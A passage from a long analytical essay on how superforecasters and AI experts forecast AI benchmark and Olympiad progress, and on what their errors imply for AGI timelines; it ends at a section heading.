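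The forecast looks further off if we count wrong answers instead of right ones. Minerva got 49.7% of the problems wrong. The experts' median implied that the best system in 2024 would reduce that to 20%, a factor of about 2.5, but o1 reduced it to 5.2%, a factor of almost ten.

For a while, the size of the improvement also depended on which scores counted. In August 2023, a commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed to a result of 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that let it write and run programs. Another replied that the question Steinhardt had commissioned excluded calculators, and that many competition problems become far easier with a machine that can try 1,000 possible answers. A two-line program can solve the digit problem above, for example, by checking all 999 numbers. The rules also excluded a method that had added about ten points to OpenAI's result, because it relied on training data they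 didn't allow. Excluding tools made a difference of almost 15 points in the summer of 2023, but little difference by the end of 2024, when o1 reached 94.8% without them.

### MMLU and QuALITY

The best score on MMLU was 67.5% in June 2022, according to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. GPT-4 scored 86.4% when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Google reported 90% for Gemini Ultra that December. The best score had risen by more than 22 points in 18 months. MMLU's creators had estimated that specialists answering in their own fields would score about 90%.

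Part of that progress had already happened when the forecasts closed. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one of the tournament's participants said they had not answered the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. The other participants were predicting a score for 2024 without knowing that OpenAI had probably come close to it already. Another commenter thought forecasters should use whatever they know, because the goal is accuracy, and a third replied that people with secret information have a duty to the company that trusted them with it.

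The forecasts already looked too low in August 2023, well before they resolved. The Metaculus community then gave a 50% chance that the best MMLU score in 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. If the percentiles were well calibrated, each chance would ideally have been nearer 5%. Steinhardt notes that the experts did better than the superforecasters despite giving narrower intervals. They did so by expecting higher scores, and he thought they might still have been overconfident about the upper end.

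The forecasts for QuALITY were the most accurate. The experts gave a 43.5% probability to a score at least as high as the eventual result, and the superforecasters gave 20.1%. The result was only a little above the median of the experts' forecasts, so the Forecasting Research Institute's description of the scores on all three benchmarks as significantly higher than participants had anticipated is too strong for the experts on QuALITY.

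### Turning percentiles into a probability

Participants gave percentiles for these questions, so estimating the chance they gave to a result requires interpolating between those percentiles. Any reasonable forecast would give a tiny chance to a score of exactly 94.8%, so the useful figure is the chance of that score or higher.

The simplest method is to draw a straight line between neighbouring percentiles. Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile is 80, her 95th is 90, and the result is 88. The result is eight-tenths of the way from 80 to 90, so it falls eight-tenths of the way from the 75th percentile to the 95th, at the 91st. She had given a 9% chance to a score of 88 or more.

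Here are the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reports for the four outcomes:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages are correct. The superforecasters' four figures add up to 38.9 and the experts' to 98.5. Dividing each total by four gives 9.7 and 24.6 after rounding.

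However, the experts' figure for MATH doesn't match a straight line through their group medians. Their 95th percentile was 95%, so a result of 94.8% or higher should have had a chance of only slightly more than 5%, but the table lists 21.4%. The reported figure may be an average of individual probabilities. If five forecasters gave a result chances of 1%, 3%, 5%, 25% and 70%, their median would be 5% and their average almost 21%. Or the tournament's question may have resolved on a lower score than Metaculus used, since the two could have had different rules about which results counted.

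A few very high forecasts can raise a group's average far above what most of its members believed. If the first explanation is right, this may have happened throughout the table, and the typical participant would have been more surprised than the averages suggest.

The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad also depends partly on an assumption about how they would have divided the lowest 5% of their probability among the earliest years. The lowest percentile that participants gave was the 5th, so they didn't have to specify that division. Another reasonable assumption might have produced 1% or 4%.

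The gap between the groups is also easy to exaggerate. The experts' probabilities are two to four times the superforecasters', but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports much more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Small differences between medians can produce large ratios between the probabilities of extreme outcomes. For example, if two groups' forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of eight points and medians of 80 and 76, the first group gives a score above 90 a chance of about 10.6% and the second gives it 4%. The medians differ by only four points, but the first probability is more than two and a half times the second.

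### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Judges mark each answer out of seven, for a maximum of 42 points. Contestants have to write a full proof, so a correct final answer with incomplete reasoning loses points. The gold medal threshold varies from year to year, and roughly the top tenth of contestants reach it.

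In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points, one short of gold. They had more help than student contestants get, since people translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. The 2025 contest took place in Australia on 15 and 16 July. No AI had reached a gold-medal score when Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* previewed it.

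OpenAI announced on 19 July that an unreleased model had scored 35 points. OpenAI had recruited three former Olympiad medallists to mark the answers. The model solved five problems, and on the sixth it reported that it had no solution instead of offering a false proof. It worked under the contestants' time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, collected statements from OpenAI researchers that the model had used no tools and that they had not built it specifically for the Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three members of the team described a general method for training models on tasks whose results are hard to check.

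Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model, which also wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. This time the Olympiad's own markers had graded the proofs, and the contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. The organisers said they couldn't vouch for the companies' methods, such as how much compute they had used or whether people had helped.

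The threshold for gold that year was 35 points, according to the forum post *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's systems both scored exactly 35, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have left them with silver. With so small a margin, it matters who marked the proofs. OpenAI chose its own markers, while Google DeepMind's result is as authoritative as a student contestant's score.

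Deciding whether AI had reached the milestone still took some judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the question as asking when AI "will win a gold medal", but no AI won one, because only pupils can enter. The institute instead accepted "gold-level performance" in July 2025. Participants surely had this in mind, since a question about actual medals would be about the contest's entry rules.

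A forecast of "not before 2026" could have been right or wrong depending on the question's wording. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) requires a system whose workings are public, and neither company's system met that requirement. A question about models that anyone could use would not have resolved that month either, because every publicly available model that independent testers tried on the same six problems scored below 40%.

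The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of a gold medal this early, which suggests that July 2025 fell before their 5th percentile, and so before their 90% interval began. The experts' 8.6% suggests that it fell between their 5th and 25th percentiles, so they considered a date this early unlikely, though still within their 90% interval.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

By 2025, predicting that AI would win a gold medal no longer required an unusual view of AI. The forum post on predictability uses estimates by METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long they take humans. OpenAI's model o3 could do 20-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The post adds nine months of progress, three for the time since o3's release and six because companies' internal models are ahead of the ones they sell. If task length doubles every three months, it would reach 160 minutes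 after those nine months. That is longer than the average of 90 minutes contestants have for each problem, and solving about 80% of the problems is close to what gold requires.

The conclusion depends heavily on the doubling time. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* shortens it from four months to three on the grounds that mathematics is easier to check than other work. The same calculation gives 95 minutes at four months, which is barely enough, and 49 minutes at seven months, which is far too little. One reply to the post objected that claims of predictability made after the event invite this sort of adjustment.

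None of those measurements existed in 2022. The best evidence then was the performance of Minerva, which got half of a set of easier problems wrong and only had to produce final answers. Forecasters could reasonably have seen Minerva's jump of more than 40 points as normal, which would have made success at the Olympiad by 2025 likely, or as a one-off, which would have made it unlikely. That uncertainty was a reason to give an early date more than a 2.3% chance.

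### How much of this could be bad luck?

A forecaster who gives a low probability to something that happens did not necessarily make a mistake. If she gives a 2% chance to each of 50 unrelated events, she should expect about one of them to happen. Only a pattern across several questions can show that her forecasts were too low.

The Olympiad result is weaker evidence for that pattern than the benchmark results. FRI could score the MATH question in 2025 whatever the result, but it could score the Olympiad question that early only because an AI had reached gold. If every system had fallen short, the question would have stayed open and been left out of the average. Early resolution always counts against people who expected a later date, as most participants in both groups did, so the four-question averages are somewhat unfair to both groups.

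Without the Olympiad, the superforecasters' average rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' from 24.6% to 30%. Well-calibrated forecasters should average about 50% on this measure over many questions, because half of all results should be above their median and half below. If the three benchmarks were independent, a well-calibrated group would average 12.2% or less about 0.8% of the time, and 30% or less about 12% of the time. (The chance that the three probabilities add up to *s* or less is *s*³/6 when *s* is no greater than 1. For the superforecasters, *s* is 0.366.)

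But the benchmarks were not independent. The same general improvement in language models raised all three scores, so a forecaster who misjudged that improvement would miss on all three. If the results were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single test, and a well-calibrated group would do as badly as the superforecasters 12% of the time and as badly as the experts 30% of the time. The actual correlation was somewhere between zero and perfect. Bad luck could easily explain the experts' misses on the benchmarks, but it could explain the superforecasters' misses only if the three scores were very closely correlated.

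Both superforecasters and domain experts expected too much progress in climate technology, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports no AI question on which they did. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the domain experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and domain experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

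The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate, so it is hard to tell how much of their advantage on AI came from knowledge of the subject and how much from a general optimism about their own field that happened to match AI progress in these years.

### Ability or leaked answers

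MATH and MMLU have been on the internet for years, and developers train their models on text from the internet, so a model might have been trained on some of the test problems and their answers. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, raised this possibility after finding that the top models could solve over 90% of MATH. The rules of such benchmarks forbid training on the test set, but they do little to stop developers from unknowingly training on copies of it.

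Leaks would have to be extensive to explain the whole miss on MATH. If the best system in 2024 could really solve 80% of the problems, as the experts' median predicted, it would have needed leaked answers to about three-quarters of the rest to score 94.8%. If it could really solve 90%, leaked answers to about half of the rest would have been enough. Moderate leakage could therefore have added a few points to the score, but the experts' median would still have been too low.

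Participants had to predict the best accepted score, so where the points came from doesn't matter for scoring the forecasts. Scores on old public tests tend to creep up because of leaks or because developers practise for them, and a careful forecaster would have allowed for this. Someone who correctly predicted models' mathematical ability but not the score still answered the question badly.

Why the scores rose matters to anyone who wants to use them as early signs of AGI. Sceptics already suspected in 2022 that the gains came from tuning systems for narrow tests, and MATH scores alone can't show whether they were right.

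The Olympiad is better evidence, because its organisers write new problems each year and keep them secret until the contest. One commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* expected that a winning system would probably have seen the problems before, or extremely similar ones. The Metaculus question under discussion counts only the current year's problems, so a system could not have seen those before. It could still have seen similar ones, since Olympiad problems draw on a limited stock of techniques and both pupils and models train on past papers. But a pupil gets full credit for combining familiar techniques into a correct new proof, as Google DeepMind's system did.

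The same commenter also doubted that a gold medal would show that AI had overtaken people in mathematics, because proving a major theorem independently takes quite different abilities. In the Sequoia Capital interview, OpenAI's team also described a wide gap between competition problems and real research. An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon, while a researcher may not know whether a statement is true or how many years it will take to find out. The gold medal came years earlier than most participants expected, but it meets only a small part of the tournament's criteria for advanced AI, which include the adversarial Turing test.

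## Who was more accurate, and what does that say about their long-range dates?

The AI domain experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on the four AI outcomes, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved by 2025, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Participants who forecast the near future well did not share a distinctive view of the risks by 2100. The AI results are a modest reason to prefer the experts' median date for advanced AI (2046) to the superforecasters' (2060). They may also be a reason to think both dates are too late, but supporting that would take a longer argument.

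### How accurate the groups were overall

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes. These questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

The answers to these questions come in different units, so it makes no sense to average, say, an error of $3 in the price of a kilogram of hydrogen with an error of 15 points on a mathematics benchmark. FRI reports accuracy in standard deviations, so a score measures how much better or worse someone did relative to the spread among forecasters.

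The usual way to build such a score is to measure how many standard deviations each person's error on a question is from the average error, then average the results across questions. Suppose the average error is $3 for hydrogen, with a standard deviation of $1, and 20 points for the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who misses by $2 and by 25 points is one standard deviation better than average on hydrogen and half a standard deviation worse on the benchmark, so her score is 0.25, the average of 1 and -0.5. For yes-or-no questions, a penalty such as the Brier score replaces the error.

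Scores like these only rank people against each other. If everyone badly underestimates AI, whoever underestimates it least gets a good score.

| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Equivalent change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate and most accurate groups of participants | 0.18 | 50th to 57th percentile |
| Median participant and educated members of the public | 1.82 | 50th to 3rd percentile |
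| Individual participants and the median of their forecasts | about 1 | 50th to 84th percentile |

(The changes in rank assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

The Forecasting Research Institute calls the result for superforecasters and experts "performance parity". The gap of 0.18 was not statistically significant. Even if it were real, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate only about 55% of the time. The public scored much lower, which suggests that the questions could separate good forecasters from poor ones and that the parity doesn't just reflect noisy scores.

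Taking the median of many forecasts improves accuracy because people who guess too high offset people who guess too low. It helps much less when everyone errs in the same direction. Five forecasts of 60, 70, 75, 80 and 85 have a median of 75. If the outcome is 75, the forecasts miss by an average of seven points and the median is right. If the outcome is 95, the forecasts miss by an average of 21 points and the median still misses by 20. Most forecasts of AI benchmark scores were too low, so taking the median could do little to correct them.

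### Why two simple rules beat individual forecasters

Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

A no-change rule can outscore even a forecaster who judges the odds of unlikely events perfectly. Suppose there are 30 independent questions, each about a disaster with a true chance of 2%. The forecaster answers 2% every time, and the rule assigns 0%. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score and the forecaster gets a slightly worse one. If at least one disaster happens, the forecaster scores better. She would probably lose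 to the rule in a single tournament, though she would come out ahead over many.

The no-change rule would have done very badly on AI. The best score on MATH was 50.3% when the participants made their forecasts and later rose to 94.8%, so the rule would have missed by more than 44 points. The experts' median forecast of 80% missed by about 15 points.

Extending the trend would have been more accurate than either. The best MATH score had risen from about 7% to 50.3% in little more than a year, and a straight line through those two scores passes 100% well before the end of 2024. Capped at 100%, this forecast would have missed by five points. FRI's algorithm may have defined the trend differently, and two scores are a weak basis for a forecast. But participants who predicted a slowdown because they thought it was the careful choice would have been more accurate if they had assumed no slowdown.

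The participants' median forecast was somewhat more accurate than their individual forecasts. FRI found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Metaculus reports a better result on its own AI questions, where forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Their Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Those forecasts combined many people's predictions, so the fair comparison is with the tournament's medians.

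### How the experts could lead on AI but not overall

The experts' overall score combines forecasts from several fields, with each expert answering questions in their own, so a lead over the superforecasters in one field can cancel a deficit in another. For example, the score counts the AI experts' forecasts of benchmarks alongside the climate experts' forecasts of hydrogen prices, which were less accurate than the superforecasters'.

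The four AI outcomes are also a small share of the 38 questions. If the experts had beaten the superforecasters by half a standard deviation on each of those four and tied with them on the other 34, their average lead across all 38 would be 0.05 standard deviations, far too small to notice. The two groups' similar overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they were equally accurate on AI.

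But the experts' lead on AI may not be statistically significant either. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its report doesn't include a significance test for the AI questions alone or the number of AI experts who answered them. Only five to nine AI experts answered the questions on compute costs and advanced AI, and about as few may have answered the benchmark questions.

If nine experts and 32 superforecasters answered, the experts' average would have to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation better than the superforecasters' to be significant at the usual 5% level. A test would miss a true lead of half a standard deviation, which would be substantial, about three times in four. Finding no significant difference between groups this small would therefore be very weak evidence that they were equally accurate.

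### How strongly the AI results favour the experts

We can also treat the two groups' forecasts as rival theories of AI progress and compare them by dividing the probability experts gave each actual outcome by the probability superforecasters gave it. The ratio is 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad.

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favour the experts' forecast by about 65 to 1. Someone who began with no preference between the two forecasts would end up more than 98% sure that the experts' was the better guide. If the outcomes all reflected the same surprise, they should count only once. A reasonable ratio to use would then be the geometric mean of the four (the fourth root of their product), which is 2.8. The same person would end up only 74% sure.

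A reader who initially favoured the superforecasters by 3 to 1 because of their record would become about 96% sure that the experts' forecast was better if the evidence favoured the experts by 65 to 1. She would be almost evenly divided if it favoured them by 2.8 to 1.

The true strength of the evidence probably lies between these figures, because the outcomes were related but partly independent. Multiplying the ratios treats them as fully independent, but a superforecaster who had learned the MATH result in advance would have raised her MMLU forecast, so the MMLU result would have surprised her less than the reported 7.2% suggests. Still, a model could get much better at exam questions without learning to write a complete mathematical proof. If the four results amount to two independent surprises, the odds are 2.8², or about 8 to 1.

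Both ends of the range are probably somewhat too high, because FRI's probabilities are for a result at least as good as the one that occurred. Suppose two equally uncertain forecasters have medians of 95 and 90, and the score turns out to be 90. The first gave a higher probability to "90 or more", although the second predicted the result exactly. A strict comparison uses the probability each forecast gave to the result itself. With bell curves of equal width for both groups, that comparison would favour the experts by about 16 to 1 if the outcomes were independent and 2 to 1 if they were a single surprise.

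The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad is also a rough estimate. At 4%, the 65 to 1 odds would fall to 37 to 1, and at 1% they would rise to about 150 to 1.

All these odds compare group forecasts, so they don't give the odds that a particular AI expert forecasts better than a particular superforecaster. One or two very high forecasts may account for most of the experts' lead. Someone choosing between two forecasters would need to know how accurate each had been.

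The same ordering appeared in forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margins. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had become better calibrated. This makes it only slightly less likely that the tournament simply had an unlucky set of superforecasters, because Steinhardt's questions also included MATH and covered some of the same years.

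### Whether accurate forecasters agreed about the long run

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust. It divided participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

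In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. A simple explanation is that most participants gave low estimates, and people who share the majority's view can guess it more easily. Some readers instead took the result as a reason to trust the low estimates, assuming that people who predict opinions well also predict events well. The 2025 result supports the simpler explanation, because the people who predicted events well did not give lower estimates.

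Both findings are about risks, and FRI's summary reports no test of whether accurate forecasters expected advanced AI earlier or later than others did. A forecaster's estimate of AI risk is a poor substitute for her timeline, since she may expect advanced AI in 2040 and think it will be harmless.

Such a test would also be unlikely to detect anything but a strong relationship. Between 55 and 58 participants gave a date for advanced AI. With that many people, a test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.36 or stronger. For the risk questions, the threshold is about 0.26 if roughly 111 people stayed to the end and answered. FRI's result therefore makes a strong link between accuracy and beliefs about risk unlikely, but a weak one could easily exist.

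Luck in the accuracy scores makes a link between skill and long-range dates harder to detect. If half of the variation in participants' accuracy came from luck, a true correlation of 0.36 between skill and dates would be measured as about 0.25.

Using only the AI questions would exclude skills with no obvious bearing on AGI, such as forecasting hydrogen prices. But it would probably find a correlation between accuracy and early AGI dates simply because AI progressed faster than most participants expected. The people most optimistic about AI would have scored best, and they would also tend to give early dates for advanced AI. The correlation would show that the optimists had been right about one period, not that people with good judgement in general expect AGI early.

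There is some evidence on whether forecasts get less accurate over longer periods, but it only covers forecasts up to about two years ahead. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, examined a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead. The median dates for advanced AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were 24 and 38 years away. FRI plans to use the questions that resolve in 2030 to test whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over five to eight.

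### From low benchmark forecasts to late dates

It is tempting to conclude that participants who were too slow on benchmarks must also have been too slow on AGI. The argument needs several premises:

1. Participants underestimated AI progress up to 2025.
2. They did so because they expected AI to advance too slowly, and not through bad luck.
3. The same expectation made their dates for advanced AI later.
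4. Benchmark scores reflect progress towards the abilities that advanced AI needs.
5. Progress will continue at something like the recent pace.

The first two premises are fairly well supported for the superforecasters, who were wrong about both benchmarks and training costs, which suggests they generally expected slow progress. The case against the experts is weaker because their errors on the benchmarks could easily have been bad luck.

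It is less clear that this expectation determined their dates. The two groups made similar benchmark forecasts for 2030, but their dates for advanced AI were 14 years apart, so something else must have caused the difference. Many of the reasons they gave for late dates, such as war or restrictive laws, are also unrelated to test scores. A forecaster who expected a war to delay AI by a decade could accept that she was wrong about MATH without changing her date.

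However, other reasons for late dates did depend on how far existing methods could go. Some teams thought deep learning was a dead end, or that scaling would soon reach its limits. For someone who thinks this way, even modest evidence can change the date by decades. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that current methods will stall and AGI will arrive around 2080, and a 40% chance that they won't stall and it will arrive around 2040. Her median date is then around 2080. If the benchmark results are three times as likely when the methods don't stall, her probability that they won't stall rises from 40% to 67%, and her median moves to around 2040.

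The premise about benchmarks and general ability faces a stronger objection, because people who follow AI closely disagree about what the progress means. Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) describes two whose views shifted in opposite directions. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI test of general reasoning and had often challenged optimistic predictions, now expected AGI sooner. He thought researchers had made big progress on major obstacles, including models' weakness at recalling and applying what they had learned. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had become more pessimistic about AI learning on the job. People improve by noticing their failures and making small adjustments, and he saw no easy way to give models this ability.

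If Patel was right, a model could get every MMLU question correct and still be no better at a job after six months than on its first day. Benchmarks with fixed questions don't test whether a model improves with experience.

One reply is that the tournament's definition of advanced AI doesn't explicitly require learning on the job. Two of its four tests, answering questions in diverse fields and solving programming problems, are much like benchmarks, so faster progress on benchmarks is direct evidence about half of the definition.

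This reply is weaker than it seems because a system has to pass all four tests, so the date for advanced AI depends on the last ability to arrive. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to master exam questions by 2030 and the adversarial Turing test by 2060. If AI masters exam questions in 2024, her first date was six years too late, but her date for advanced AI is still 2060. She should change it only if she thinks the same improvements also bring the Turing test closer. They probably do to some extent, since judges can ask the machine exam questions and mathematical puzzles, but judges can also look for remaining weaknesses.

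Sceptics can also question whether the pace will last. The results up to 2025 could reflect a single three-year burst of progress, as developers exploited what language models made possible, and a long plateau could follow. Earlier bursts in AI ended in disappointment.

The gains came from several methods, though. Minerva's came from its specialised training data, and o1's from reasoning at length. The systems that reached gold standard at the Olympiad could also write full proofs. So far, when one approach has begun to yield smaller gains, developers have found another.

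Progress also remained fast in 2025, when forecasters had come to expect it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a later group's predictions with that year's results. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, they expected the best score to rise from 24.5% to 60%, and it reached 72.6%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, another benchmark, by 20 points. If the rapid progress behind the earlier results had already been slowing, these forecasts should have been too high. The results don't rule out a later plateau, when spending or data might run short.

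### How far the dates should move

Even if we accept the whole argument, favouring the experts makes the date earlier by about ten years at most. If we start by giving equal weight to the superforecasters' and the AI domain experts' forecasts for advanced AI, and draw straight lines between each group's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, the combined median is about 2056. If the AI results favour the experts by 2.8 to 1, the median moves to about 2052. At 65 to 1, it moves to 2046, and further evidence for the experts could not make it any earlier, because the calculation considers only these two views.

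Both groups underestimated AI progress, so a view that expected faster progress might deserve more weight than either group's. If a forecaster had given each of the four AI outcomes a 50% chance, the results would favour her over the experts by 31 to 1 with the outcomes treated as independent, or by 2.4 to 1 with them treated as a single surprise. These ratios are almost as large as those favouring the experts over the superforecasters.

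These odds should count for less than odds based on forecasts people made in 2022, because a successful forecaster is easy to invent after the event. We also couldn't infer from her success on benchmarks when she expected advanced AI. She might have given a date well before 2046, or she might have expected high test scores soon but, like Patel, a long wait for machines that can learn on the job.

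## Why were the AI forecasts too low, and did other forecasters do better?

Almost everyone who made numerical forecasts of language models' progress in 2021 and 2022 underestimated it, including machine-learning researchers, professional forecasters and the tournament's AI experts. The superforecasters did worse than several people who had the same public information, probably because they knew the field less well and treated slow change as the safe assumption. A later group came much closer with one-year forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025, but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Early results for 2026 suggest that forecasts are again too low.

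### Steinhardt's 2021 contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, which pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool per benchmark. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the first predictions with the results.

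| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | about 68% |

Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasts. The errors were smaller on the other two benchmarks, which tested computer vision. Systems improved somewhat faster than predicted at recognising actions in videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising images altered to fool them.

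The size of the MATH error was partly luck. Google published Minerva's score within a day of the deadline. If it had waited a week, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. The MMLU error didn't depend on the timing of a single paper.

These results were public by July 2022, more than three months before the tournament closed, so participants had a recent warning about two of the benchmarks they were forecasting.

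### Was 2022 a bad year to forecast from?

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, while OpenAI was keeping GPT-4 secret. Forecasters therefore had a good excuse for underestimating progress on MMLU, where GPT-4 soon far exceeded the best public score at the time.

Other forecasters did better with the same information. On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd expected a little more progress than he did, and he judged its forecasts slightly better than his own.

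In July, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%. Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August to revise their answers, but the result still fell far outside the range they gave. Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus above the tournament's experts, followed by its superforecasters and then Hypermind's forecasters.

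Steinhardt's advantage shrank when he looked further ahead. His median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as the tournament experts' 80%, and the actual score was 94.8%. His contest's deadlines fell in June, so his forecast may have been for a date six months earlier than theirs. He allowed for higher scores than the experts did, with a 95th percentile of 97.5% against their 95%, and he credits this to practice at calibration.

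Timing therefore explains part of both groups' errors, since few participants could have known about GPT-4 and none could have known how much investment would follow ChatGPT. It doesn't explain why the superforecasters did worse than the experts, who were forecasting in the same months.

### Did it help to know machine learning?

Expertise in machine learning didn't help much in 2021. Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, was surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected 52% on MATH by 2025. He wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. Alexander Wei, one of his doctoral students, predicted 30% for July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Wei later worked on OpenAI's Olympiad model and recalled this forecast when he announced the model's result, in posts reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

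Cotra collected broader evidence in *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 essay in Planned Obsolescence. The group AI Impacts had surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and mid-2022 about when AI would reach various milestones. The 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but researchers expected progress in games and robotics too early and progress in language and programming too late. They thought AI would be able to write code for simple algorithms, such as a standard list-sorting method, in about 2026, but it could do so in 2021.

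The 2022 forecasts were less accurate, even though researchers made them around the time of the surprising results on the MATH benchmark. The researchers expected it to be years before AI could write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT could do it a few months later.

A lack of technical knowledge can't be the main reason the forecasts were low, because people with plenty of it also forecast too low. It better explains the gap between the tournament's two groups. AI researchers were more likely to have heard of Minerva as soon as it appeared, and to understand that its method was not close to a limit.

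Steinhardt suggests that incentives mattered too. He had based his low opinion of experts' forecasts on hallway conversations, whereas the tournament's experts wrote down probabilities and had some money at stake. He adds that experts who volunteer to forecast may be better at it than those who don't.

### Which past to extrapolate from

Slow historical trends misled both groups. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got bigger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Extending that trend would have led to a predicted score not far above 7%.

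A commenter on Steinhardt's first review suggested looking instead at how scores on other benchmarks had changed soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same rise as later occurred on MATH. The commenter admitted to having the benefit of hindsight, and it is easy to find one such precedent afterwards, but this one would have been useful even to a forecaster who thought such jumps were rare.

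Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a slow year that ends with a score of 13%, and a 20% chance to a jump to 50%. Her median is still 13%, but her 95th percentile is 50%. The forecasters' central guess was defensible in 2021, but they gave too little probability to a jump. Hypermind's software contributed to this by limiting how wide some forecasts could be. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result fell outside his interval because of this limit. He didn't think the limit excused his MATH forecast.

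MATH may also have looked harder than it was. The human scores of 40% to 90% came from people who had one hour to solve 20 problems without calculators. A commenter on Cotra's essay downloaded the problems and concluded that many, perhaps most, needed only routine methods, so the low human scores might reflect the time limit.

The experts also relied on slow trends, most clearly when they forecast spending, but the superforecasters seem to have relied on them more. The superforecasters had earned their reputations largely on geopolitical questions, where assuming that little will change often works well.

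*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a set that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 and found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little progress. Forecasters did persistently underestimate what language models could do and how much money companies would put into them. These underestimates don't imply that forecasters should predict faster progress on every AI question.

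### The charge of groupthink

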